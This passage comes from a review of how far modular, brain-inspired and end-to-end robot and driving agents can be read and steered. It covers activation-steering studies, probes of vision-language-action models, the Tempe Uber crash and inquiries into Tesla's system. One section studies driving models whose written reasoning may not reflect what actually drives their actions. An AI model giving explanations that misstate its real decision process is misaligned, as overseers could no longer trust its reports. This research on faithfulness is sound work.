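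A person sharing a room with the robot would also want to predict which way it will turn, not just whether it will succeed. The modular agent's exploration goal and planned path might well help with this, but Gervet and colleagues did not test it.

### From modular to brain-inspired

The modular agents in these trials take almost nothing from neuroscience. Their maps and path planners come from robotics, and PDDL comes from research on automated planning. Brains also keep maps and plan ahead, but this resemblance did not help anyone diagnose the agents, which weakens the argument that these results support the brain's way of dividing the work. Gervet and colleagues could read the robot's map because each square had a fixed size and each layer had a label. Knowing about maps in the hippocampus would not have helped them discover that a reflection in a mirror had put a second bed on the map.

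The results are therefore most relevant to brain-inspired agents whose parts exchange signals with fixed meanings, such as the locations and orientations that Monty's parts exchange. They are less relevant to NeuroVLA, whose planner passes on a learned vector that nobody has fully deciphered. The household robot has a readable design and is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience, but its builders compared it with another modular system, not with an end-to-end policy.

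A fairer trial would compare three agents with the same sensors and training data: one with modules based on the brain, one with modules that engineers chose for convenience, and one trained end to end. Researchers could plant a fault in each, such as a camera that confuses two colours, and measure how often engineers find it and how long they take. They would also have to match the agents' success rates, since an agent that rarely fails is easier to predict whatever its design. If both modular agents beat the end-to-end policy by the same amount, the advantage would come from having modules rather than from copying the brain.

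## How far end-to-end policies can be read and steered

Gervet and colleagues could say what their end-to-end policy did in people's homes but not why. Other researchers have looked inside end-to-end policies and, in some, found goals and plans they could change. The more researchers can read and change in end-to-end policies, the less advantage a brain-inspired design has.

### A maze solver that heads for the cheese or the corner

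Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. The network receives a small picture of the maze and outputs a move. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

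The researchers first tried to predict whether the policy would go to the cheese or the corner without examining its internals. They took about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split and fitted a simple statistical model to the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the path length from the split to the cheese. On held-out mazes, the model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance improved the predictions even after they accounted for path length, although only path length matters for reaching the cheese quickly.

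About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of values laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels with high values where the cheese is, and replaced their values with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the parting square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11%, so the channels seem to carry something besides the cheese's position.

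To make the agent ignore the cheese, they ran the network at the starting square twice, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and took the difference:

cheese vector = activity with cheese − activity without cheese

They subtracted this vector from the network's activity at every step. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the parting square. In all but a few of their examples, the agent moved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector didn't change how often the agent went for the cheese, perhaps because the network's activity already encoded the cheese's presence.

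A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position. The vector in effect hid cheese near one location rather than reducing a general attraction to cheese, so someone who wanted the agent to ignore cheese everywhere would have to compute a new vector for each location.

They also built a vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a version in which a path reached further up. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing. The vector often worked in other mazes too. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

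They could also use the same channels to steer the agent, though only crudely. When they set one value in one of these channels to 5.5, out of 32,768 values at that point in the network, the agent often headed for the matching spot in the maze. They measured the agent's per-step probability of following the path to each square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

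### Plans inside a Sokoban player

An end-to-end policy can also develop a plan that people can read. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planner or world model. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and runs three rounds of calculation before every move.

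Bush and colleagues first probed for planned moves. They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Each probe predicted one of these values from only the network's 32 numbers for one square. On new games, these probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. This comparison guards against a problem Béna and Goodman had met, in which the probe computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Probes that also received the eight neighbouring squares did barely better, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

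To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues then drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of calculation, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games, a direct route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one because the direct route was blocked. These are selected examples, but a broader test supports them. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately as it continued to calculate.

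Finally, they altered the plans. A trained probe contains one list of 32 weights for each of its five answers. Adding the list for "left" to a square's activity should make the network treat "left" as its plan there:

new activity at a square = old activity + probe weights for the chosen answer

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent would normally solve by the short route. They added a vector for "never" at squares along the short route and a vector for a direction at the start of the long one. In 200 levels, the agent itself had to take the long route, and in another 200 it had to push a box along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level using the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

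| Layer altered | Agent takes detour | Same, random vectors | Box takes detour | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plan drives behaviour. The score also roughly checks for side effects, since an edit that merely confused the agent would have counted as a failure. The random-vector control is noisier than the averages suggest. In the third layer, its scores for the agent's detour had a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one random vector must have worked quite often.

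In these levels, a person could read and redirect the agent's route about as directly as the planned path of a robot with a map. This was easier than it would be in most robots because the network keeps one set of numbers for each square, so the researchers knew where to look, and because the game is simple enough for them to guess which facts a plan would contain. A VLA has neither this square-by-square layout nor such a simple task.

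### Speed and height in a VLA

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a way to search a VLA for concepts without any new training data. Each layer of a VLA contains a bank of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the layer's output, in proportion to how active it is:

output = sum over neurons of (activity × fixed vector)

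These vectors have the same format as the final signal that the model converts into scores for the words in its vocabulary, so researchers can list the words whose scores each vector raises most. For one vector in the model underlying the VLA π0, these include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Häon and colleagues counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 words had something in common. They found such vectors at similar rates in π0 and in the original image-and-text model, so robot training had left most of these concepts in place even though π0 outputs only actions.

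To steer a robot, the researchers selected a cluster of neurons whose words suggested a concept such as slowness, and held those neurons at a fixed activity while the robot worked. They tested this in simulation with OpenVLA on ten long tasks, using clusters of 10 or 20 neurons and several activation strengths. On average, the gripper moved 27.7% further with a "fast" cluster than with a "slow" one, and 148.5% further in the most extreme setting. They report effect sizes from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the effect was negligible and apparently in the wrong direction. Activating an "up" cluster only in the late layers moved the gripper almost as far as activating it in all layers, while activating it only in the early layers hardly moved the gripper.

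Häon and colleagues then trained a version of π0 on a physical arm, a UR5, with two small sets of demonstrations. One showed people carrying a toy penguin at various heights, and the other showed them moving a toy seal at various speeds. The instructions did not mention height or speed. Over ten runs for each condition, steering with the "low" cluster produced the lowest paths, and steering with the "slow" cluster produced the smallest steps. Both had more effect than adding the word to the instruction, while steering with random neurons changed little. But the "high" and "fast" clusters barely changed the arm's behaviour. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast.

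The speed result is also indirect. The arm carried out the unsteered actions throughout, and the researchers compared these with the actions the steered model predicted at each moment. The steered model never drove the arm at its slower speed, so the experiment did not test whether small changes would add up.

An engineer who only wants a slower arm can set a speed limit in the low-level controller, which is simpler and more reliable than steering the model. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a concept such as "slow" has a causal role in a VLA. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

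### Instructions that five VLAs register but often do not need

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared five VLAs over more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. In one experiment they replaced the instruction with an empty one. The table shows success rates for tasks where the scene gives strong clues about what to do and for tasks where it leaves the goal open.

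| VLA | Clear scene, correct instruction | Clear scene, no instruction | Ambiguous scene, correct instruction | Ambiguous scene, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | – | – |

Most of these VLAs often succeeded without an instruction when the scene made the task obvious. SmolVLA did not in this simulator, although in another it kept an 82% success rate on easy tasks. π0.5 also failed to respond to the meaning of a negative instruction, doing the task in 29 of 30 runs when Grant and colleagues told it not to.

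Yet a probe on the late layers of every model identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Grant and colleagues' explanation is that the models encode the instruction but use it only when they cannot determine the goal from the scene. Training adjusts a VLA to reproduce demonstrated movements, and if the scene already predicts the movement, nothing in training forces the model to use the words as well. The probe's task was also easy, because telling an empty instruction from a correct or negated one requires much less than knowing which object the user wants.

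Information about the goal can affect the arm's movement under other conditions. Most of these VLAs have one part that processes images and language and another, the action expert, that generates movement. Grant and colleagues gave the models no instruction and edited the first part's activity at the positions where the instruction would normally be. This restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs, while random edits of the same size and edits for the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate language part.

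### Replaying one task during another

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activity during one task, then used it to overwrite the model's activity while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. They compared each resulting movement with the movements for both tasks and calculated how often it was closer to the recorded task's, leaving out near-ties. If the movements were no closer to one task than the other overall, the score would be about 50%.

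| VLA | Success at the instructed task | Movements closer to the recorded task |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0% | 99.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52.1% |

In the top three models, the recording controlled the robot almost completely, though near-ties made up 60% of X-VLA's steps. In the bottom two, the recording stopped the robot from doing its task but didn't clearly make it do another. SmolVLA's figure combines results from two parts of the model. Recordings in the action expert won 78.6% of the time and sent the arm to the wrong place, whereas recordings in the vision-language part won 25.6% of the time and mostly made the robot stall.

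The experiment also worked on a physical UR10e arm running π0.5, which had to either put a soft toy in a bowl or stack two blocks. When the instruction asked for the toy, the block recording made the arm stack blocks in all 26 runs. When the instruction asked for blocks, the toy recording made it move the toy in 18 of 26 runs. The arm never did the other task without a recording, and did so in only one of 48 runs with random changes of the same size.

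Then the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or on whatever block was there. They conclude that VLAs store "coordinate-bound" motor programs, which send the arm to a place instead of to an object. They give this as the reason small layout changes make VLAs fail. In an earlier robustness benchmark they cite, small shifts in object position cut success rates to zero for OpenVLA and π0 and to at most 38% for π0.5.

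The replay test supports this conclusion less well than it appears to from the figures. In π0.5, the researchers used a recording to overwrite the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every step and at every position that encodes the coming movement. Very little calculation remains after those layers, so the recording probably contained the finished movement, which would make any policy reach for the object's old position. Without the recording, the arm went to the object's new position. The experiment shows where π0.5 holds its movements just before output. The robustness benchmark is better evidence that VLAs depend on the layouts they trained on.

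### Which words matter, and which inputs matter when

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed instructions in smaller ways. For each of 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, they replaced a word with a synonym or a more general term ("apple" with "fruit"), reversed a direction ("left" with "right"), named an object absent from the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then copied activity, one layer at a time, from the run with the original instruction into the run with the changed one, and measured how far this moved the predicted action towards or away from the demonstration.

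The two models Wulff and Cangelosi tested, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, reacted most strongly to reversed directions. They also reacted strongly to a missing instruction, but little when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. In GR00T, this had almost the same effect as using a synonym for an object that was there. A user who asks such a robot for something that isn't there may therefore get no sign that anything is wrong, although Wulff and Cangelosi did not run the robots to check.

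The error measure also limits what the model's reaction to direction words can show. It always compares the prediction with the original demonstration, so if the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, the error rises whether the model correctly aims right or simply becomes confused. The results show that direction words influence the action, but not that the model understands them.

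Copying activity layer by layer is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a cheaper estimate and then checked it against exact copying on some layers:

estimated effect = (original activity − changed activity) · gradient of the error

For GR00T, the estimates and exact results had a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, and for reversed directions the two methods gave effects with opposite signs. Someone who used only the estimates on π0.5 would have been largely wrong about which layers matter.

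In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied when in a task each input matters. They split a successful run into phases at points where the robot's movement changed, then repeated the run with some inputs replaced during some phases. They replaced camera images with an average image, the instruction with an empty one, and the robot's posture readings with average readings. Each altered run continued to its end, so the effects of an early change could build up or fade.

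They scored each input in each phase by how much it added to the chance of success, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time with its camera working throughout, 80% if the camera works only in the early phase or only in the late phase, and 10% if it never works. The early images add 70 percentage points if the late ones are missing and 10 if they are present, so their average contribution is 40, and the same is true of the late images. If an engineer removes only one set at a time, neither looks essential, because the other can largely make up for it.

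Kim and Park applied their method to OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks, and in 25 of them the most important input changed between phases. Where an early and a late input overlapped, replacing the early one made the late one about 3.3 times as valuable. The robot could also recover and finish the task without returning to its original path. The method identified the inputs needed for success better than a test of how much each input changed the next action.

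Operators can learn from this, for example, when in a task a blocked camera would matter most, but not what the network does with the image. Kim and Park also used one fixed starting arrangement for each task, so the phases and scores may differ in another layout.

### Whether written reasoning drives the action

Some VLAs generate a written explanation of their reasoning before they act. A driving model might generate text saying that a fallen tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear, and it will change lanes. If the text determined the action, it would be the most convenient explanation available, since anyone could read it before the model acted.

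*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of such text. Reasoning is functional if it improves the model's decisions, and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. It can be functional without being faithful. For instance, writing more text might give a model extra computation that helps it drive, even if the stated reasons aren't the ones it acts on.

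They also distinguish two levels of faithfulness. For mechanistic faithfulness, the action must depend on the text. In their model, information passes along a chain:

observation → scene description → justification → chosen manoeuvre → path

Mechanistic faithfulness requires that if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car turns right, and that the camera image has no other route for restoring the original decision. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the written steps agree with one another and with the scene. Every mechanistically faithful model would pass a perfect check of behavioural faithfulness, but so would a model that chose its path first and then wrote a consistent explanation.

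Taken literally, the mechanistic definition is too strict for a working car. The words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is, so the last step also needs the camera image. A more realistic requirement would be that the text determines the manoeuvre and the image determines only how the car carries it out.

Foutter and colleagues first examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models, comparing a version trained on demonstrations with one trained further by trial and error to make its path more accurate. An annotator judged whether the reasoning in 200 pairs of responses differed and whether it matched the scene. The further training improved steering most reliably where it had also improved the reasoning. But steering often improved where neither version's reasoning matched the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. The reasoning text was therefore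 only loosely linked to the driving, though 200 examples split into several categories are too few to establish the strength of that link.

They then trained a second network, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies within five pairs of steps, such as the justification and the path, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. Behavioural faithfulness was 4% higher than with training that only aligned the reasoning with the action, and 18% higher than with training on path errors. Driving performance remained competitive.

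They also edited driving scenes to create rare situations and checked whether the model's stated reasons and actions changed to match. The model trained with Pinocchio responded 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. This comes closer to a causal test, but the edits changed the scene, and a model whose actions didn't depend on its text could still respond correctly to a tree in the road. Testing whether the text affects the actions would require changing the sentence about the tree while keeping the scene the same. Because the text may not affect the actions, an engineer investigating a crash should treat a VLA's written reasons as a lead to check.

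### How much the methods explain and disturb

None of these studies reports what share of an agent's behaviour its explanations cover. In the maze, the forecast based on the three distances made about two fifths fewer errors than a constant guess, but it used nothing from inside the network. The Sokoban plan covers most of what its agent does, since the agent does little except move and push boxes. For VLAs, the explanations cover isolated aspects, such as how fast the arm moves or which part of the network holds the goal.

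Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features, should in principle cover more. Grant and colleagues trained over 520 of them and found features for 79 concepts. But accurately reconstructing the activity did not always preserve behaviour. When they averaged π0.5's activity over the positions for the coming movement, the autoencoder reproduced more than 95% of the variation. Putting this reconstruction back into the network cut success from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from gripping it. Autoencoders that handled each position separately kept success at about 81%. SmolVLA did equally well with either kind, so a method that works on one VLA may not work on another.

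Switching off single features gave equally uneven results. It had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, probably because several features carry the same concept. But in most layers of the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, it cut success by 50 points or more in at least 40% of combinations. An operator needs an effect between these extremes, which changes one aspect of the movement but leaves the robot able to finish its task.

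Steering results vary with how much the researchers tried to change. Replacing a whole task worked almost every time in three VLAs, but it required a recording of the other task and overrode the robot's response to the scene. Adjusting one property of a movement, as with the clusters for "high" and "fast", interfered less with the robot's behavior but was less reliable. Häon and colleagues' main results cover height, speed and distance, but not how often the steered robots still completed their tasks, which is also needed to judge how controllable they were. The Sokoban study comes closest to reporting both the effect of steering and task completion.

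Grant and colleagues list six earlier studies that intervened inside VLAs, none of which tested a brain-inspired agent, though such work may exist outside the VLA literature. Researchers have used simpler interventions on small brain-inspired networks. Wang and colleagues used decision trees to describe how neurons in a worm-inspired driving controller responded, then removed neurons from it, and Soligo and colleagues reversed the signs of whole clusters. Among larger agents, NeuroVLA is the obvious one to test, because its planner is an ordinary vision-language model to which all these methods apply. If the same edits redirected NeuroVLA more reliably than π0.5, with less damage to the rest of the task, that would be direct evidence for the brain-inspired design.

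## What self-driving cars show

Companies have tried both modular and end-to-end designs in cars on public roads. Early self-driving cars used separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, while several companies now train large networks end to end. None of these systems copies a brain. Waymo calls two parts of its model "Think Fast" and "Think Slow", after a distinction in psychology, but it split them because fast reactions and reasoning about unusual scenes need different networks. Cars can therefore provide evidence on whether readable modules help people explain failures, but not on whether basing those modules on neuroscience helps.

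Road crashes also bring in investigators who did not design the system, which hardly ever happens with laboratory robots.

### A crash in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

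The system combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect each object and label it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as standing still. Finally, the planner changed the car's speed or direction if an object's predicted path crossed the car's path.

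Whenever the system changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's past positions to predict its path. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so with each new label the system lost the evidence that the woman was crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
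| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Keeping the same label for a moment did not help much, because the system assigned vehicles and bicycles a goal along the road, and she was walking across it. The system never labelled her a pedestrian. If it had, it would still have assigned her no goal, because she was not near a crosswalk, but it could have predicted her crossing from her speed as long as it kept that label.

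At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible and the system recognised an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, the system then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't warn the operator when this delay began.

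When the second was over, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

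The system could have stopped the car if it had predicted her path earlier. At 2.6 seconds, the car was a little under 50 metres away and travelling at 44.6 mph. Within Uber's limits, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, during which it would have covered about 26 metres, and then another 16 metres to stop. The total of 42 metres would have left several metres to spare, without triggering the one-second delay. (This is a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, and ignores any lag in the brakes.)

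### What the records explained

The NTSB could reconstruct all this because Uber supplied detailed data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The records also show that the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, which it had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. Its speed fell from 44.8 to 40.5 mph in the last four seconds before the alert, and someone who knew only that might think it was reacting to the woman.

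This is strong evidence that readable signals between modules help people diagnose a failure. Investigators could identify the rule that discarded past positions, the rule that delayed braking, and when each one mattered. Uber could then change each rule separately. It made the system keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a collision. The records were less informative about why the labels changed so often, because they list each label and the sensor it came from, but not which features of the sensor data led to it.

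Readable modules did not prevent the crash. The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, and the predictor and planner followed their rules. The system failed because its designers let one module change its labels often and made another depend on those labels staying the same. An engineer who tested the predictor only on objects with steady labels would have found nothing wrong. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so ordinary driving was not enough to reveal the danger either.

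The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off while it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. Volvo has an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Still, the result supports having a second system check the first.

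The architecture only partly caused the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators were among the contributing factors.

### Waymo's learned signals and readable objects

One response to the Tempe crash would be to pass more information between modules. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues more broadly that engineers cannot list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. A format written by hand will store some details that don't matter and discard others that do, as Uber's discarded the woman's past positions.

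In December 2025, Waymo described its alternative in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. One network, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A second, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes around it are clear, this network can prompt the car to take another route. A third network, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

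The networks exchange learned vectors, and Waymo trains them together, using errors in the final output to adjust all three. In that sense the system is end-to-end, although it has modules. But the model also outputs a list of objects with their attributes, along with features of the road, in a form that people and other software can read. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check the list to see whether the encoder missed any objects.

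The list is less informative about why the car chose a path. If a cyclist appears on it and the car still drives too close, an engineer can rule out a simple failure to detect the cyclist. But the decoder also receives learned vectors, which may represent the cyclist's position or likely movement differently from the list. In Uber's system, the planner used the same label and predicted path that investigators read. To find out whether Waymo's decoder uses the listed objects in the same way, an engineer would have to change an entry, keep the vectors fixed, and see whether the path changed.

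Waymo also uses a separate onboard layer to check every path the model proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), this layer blocks any path that violates physical constraints or traffic laws, or risks a collision. It resembles LeCun's guardrail costs, except that it can reject a plan outright instead of weighing safety against progress.

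Waymo calls this check independent but says it uses AI methods, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Its earlier account says the main model's outputs include signals for checking paths. If the check relies on the same detected objects as the planner, both could miss the same pedestrian, and the check would approve a path that hits her. It would still reject such a path if the encoder had detected the pedestrian.

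### Why both companies moved away from small modules

Tesla has used both designs. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said at a conference in 2025 that the company used to prefer an explicit, modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". According to Understanding AI, Tesla had replaced that approach with an end-to-end design a couple of years earlier. Elluswamy said Tesla switched because "codifying human values was really difficult".

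A car behind a cyclist on a narrow road can wait, pass closely, or cross the centre line to leave more room. To write rules for this choice, an engineer has to decide how much risk to accept to avoid a delay, and then do the same for thousands of other situations. A network can learn such trade-offs from examples of good driving, so the engineer doesn't have to state them. But when the car passes too closely, the engineer has no written trade-off to inspect.

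Elluswamy's remark is better evidence than most general claims about modular systems because he was speaking for a company that had worked with both designs and profits from promoting the end-to-end one. It is still one engineer's judgement, and he gave no figure for how much easier debugging was.

Waymo abandoned its many small modules too. That design, which the company now calls "modular spaghetti", became impossible to maintain as the system grew. Waymo now prefers a few large models that learn from data which details matter. It rejects what it calls a pure end-to-end system, arguing that people can't easily understand how such a system makes decisions. Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). The company's August post gives no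 measurements from the systems it tried.

Waymo and Tesla both have money at stake in how people see these designs. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour it because of its long head start in testing. Optimism about Tesla's self-driving project has helped its share price, and Wayve, a British company with a similar approach, raised $1 billion after presenting itself as a break with older methods. Understanding AI suspects that the designs differ less than either side admits. For example, Wayve calls its design end-to-end, but its own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

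### What investigators have found out about Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation into FSD running red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in total.

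In six of the crash reports, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. At least some of these cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA suggested that the fault might be repeatable. A person could therefore have predicted trouble at that junction without knowing anything about the network. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but the document doesn't describe the fix or show whether it would work at similar junctions.

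Some drivers also complained that the car's screen displayed the wrong signal, which can help locate the fault. If the screen showed green when the light was red, the system probably failed to detect the signal correctly. If it showed red and the car went anyway, the fault probably arose later, much as some vision-language-action models registered an instruction that did not control the arm. But the screen may not show the information that the driving network used. NHTSA set out to assess whether FSD can detect signals, display them and respond to them, and followed up in December with *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

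An older NHTSA investigation concerns crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras could no longer see properly, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla found that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

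Investigators could trace some faults to detection or warning, even in an end-to-end system. They could not always count the cases, because Tesla's limited data and labelling kept it from identifying every relevant crash consistently. The investigation also covers several generations of software. The fatal crash in November 2023 may have involved the older, more modular version, since Tesla was changing its design around that time.

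In March 2026, NHTSA extended the investigation to 3.2 million vehicles and raised it to an engineering analysis, a step that Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) describes as necessary before the agency can seek a recall. The questions it sent in July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), give some idea of what Tesla may be able to inspect. For each crash, NHTSA asked for:

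- vehicle logs and video, with and without annotations;
- a recreation of what the driver's screen would have displayed;
- a rendering of the path FSD planned, including relevant road users.

The letter also contains questions about two components that detect poor visibility, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including their training data, thresholds, false alarms and missed detections. Tesla's system therefore has at least some parts with stated jobs, which engineers can test separately. With a planned path and a list of detected road users, an investigator could tell whether a car never detected an obstacle or detected it and planned to drive into it. In the second case, the investigator would still have to intervene on the network itself to explain the plan.

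Other records can show whether the software was driving at all. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential road in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a person inside a house. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary findings, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirm that he had engaged it, but data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The investigation is still open. Any car that logs pedal use can provide this evidence, whatever the design of its software.

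Outsiders also depend on what a company discloses to understand why its cars act as they do. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public can't tell whether the company knows why the cars stopped. A fully modular car would be just as hard for outsiders to understand if its maker withheld the records.

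Comparing the Tempe report directly with the Tesla investigations would be unfair. Uber's vehicle was a test car full of recording equipment, and the NTSB took 20 months to study one crash. NHTSA is looking for defects across millions of privately owned cars, often starting from a driver's complaint, and has not finished. Some of the difference in detail comes from the data and time available, so it would remain even if both cars had the same architecture.

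### Why crash rates cannot settle the question

Waymo claims that its cars have over 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers where it operates. Even if independent researchers confirmed this and found that Tesla did worse, they could not attribute the gap to architecture, because Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Glare can blind a camera whether its images go to a separate detection module or straight into a single network, and one of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The visibility crashes may therefore be due more to sensors than to end-to-end learning.

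The cars also drive in different places. Waymo runs its service in selected cities that it has mapped in advance, whereas Tesla owners can use FSD on a much wider range of roads. The risk of hitting a pedestrian is very different over a mile of motorway than over a mile in a city centre.

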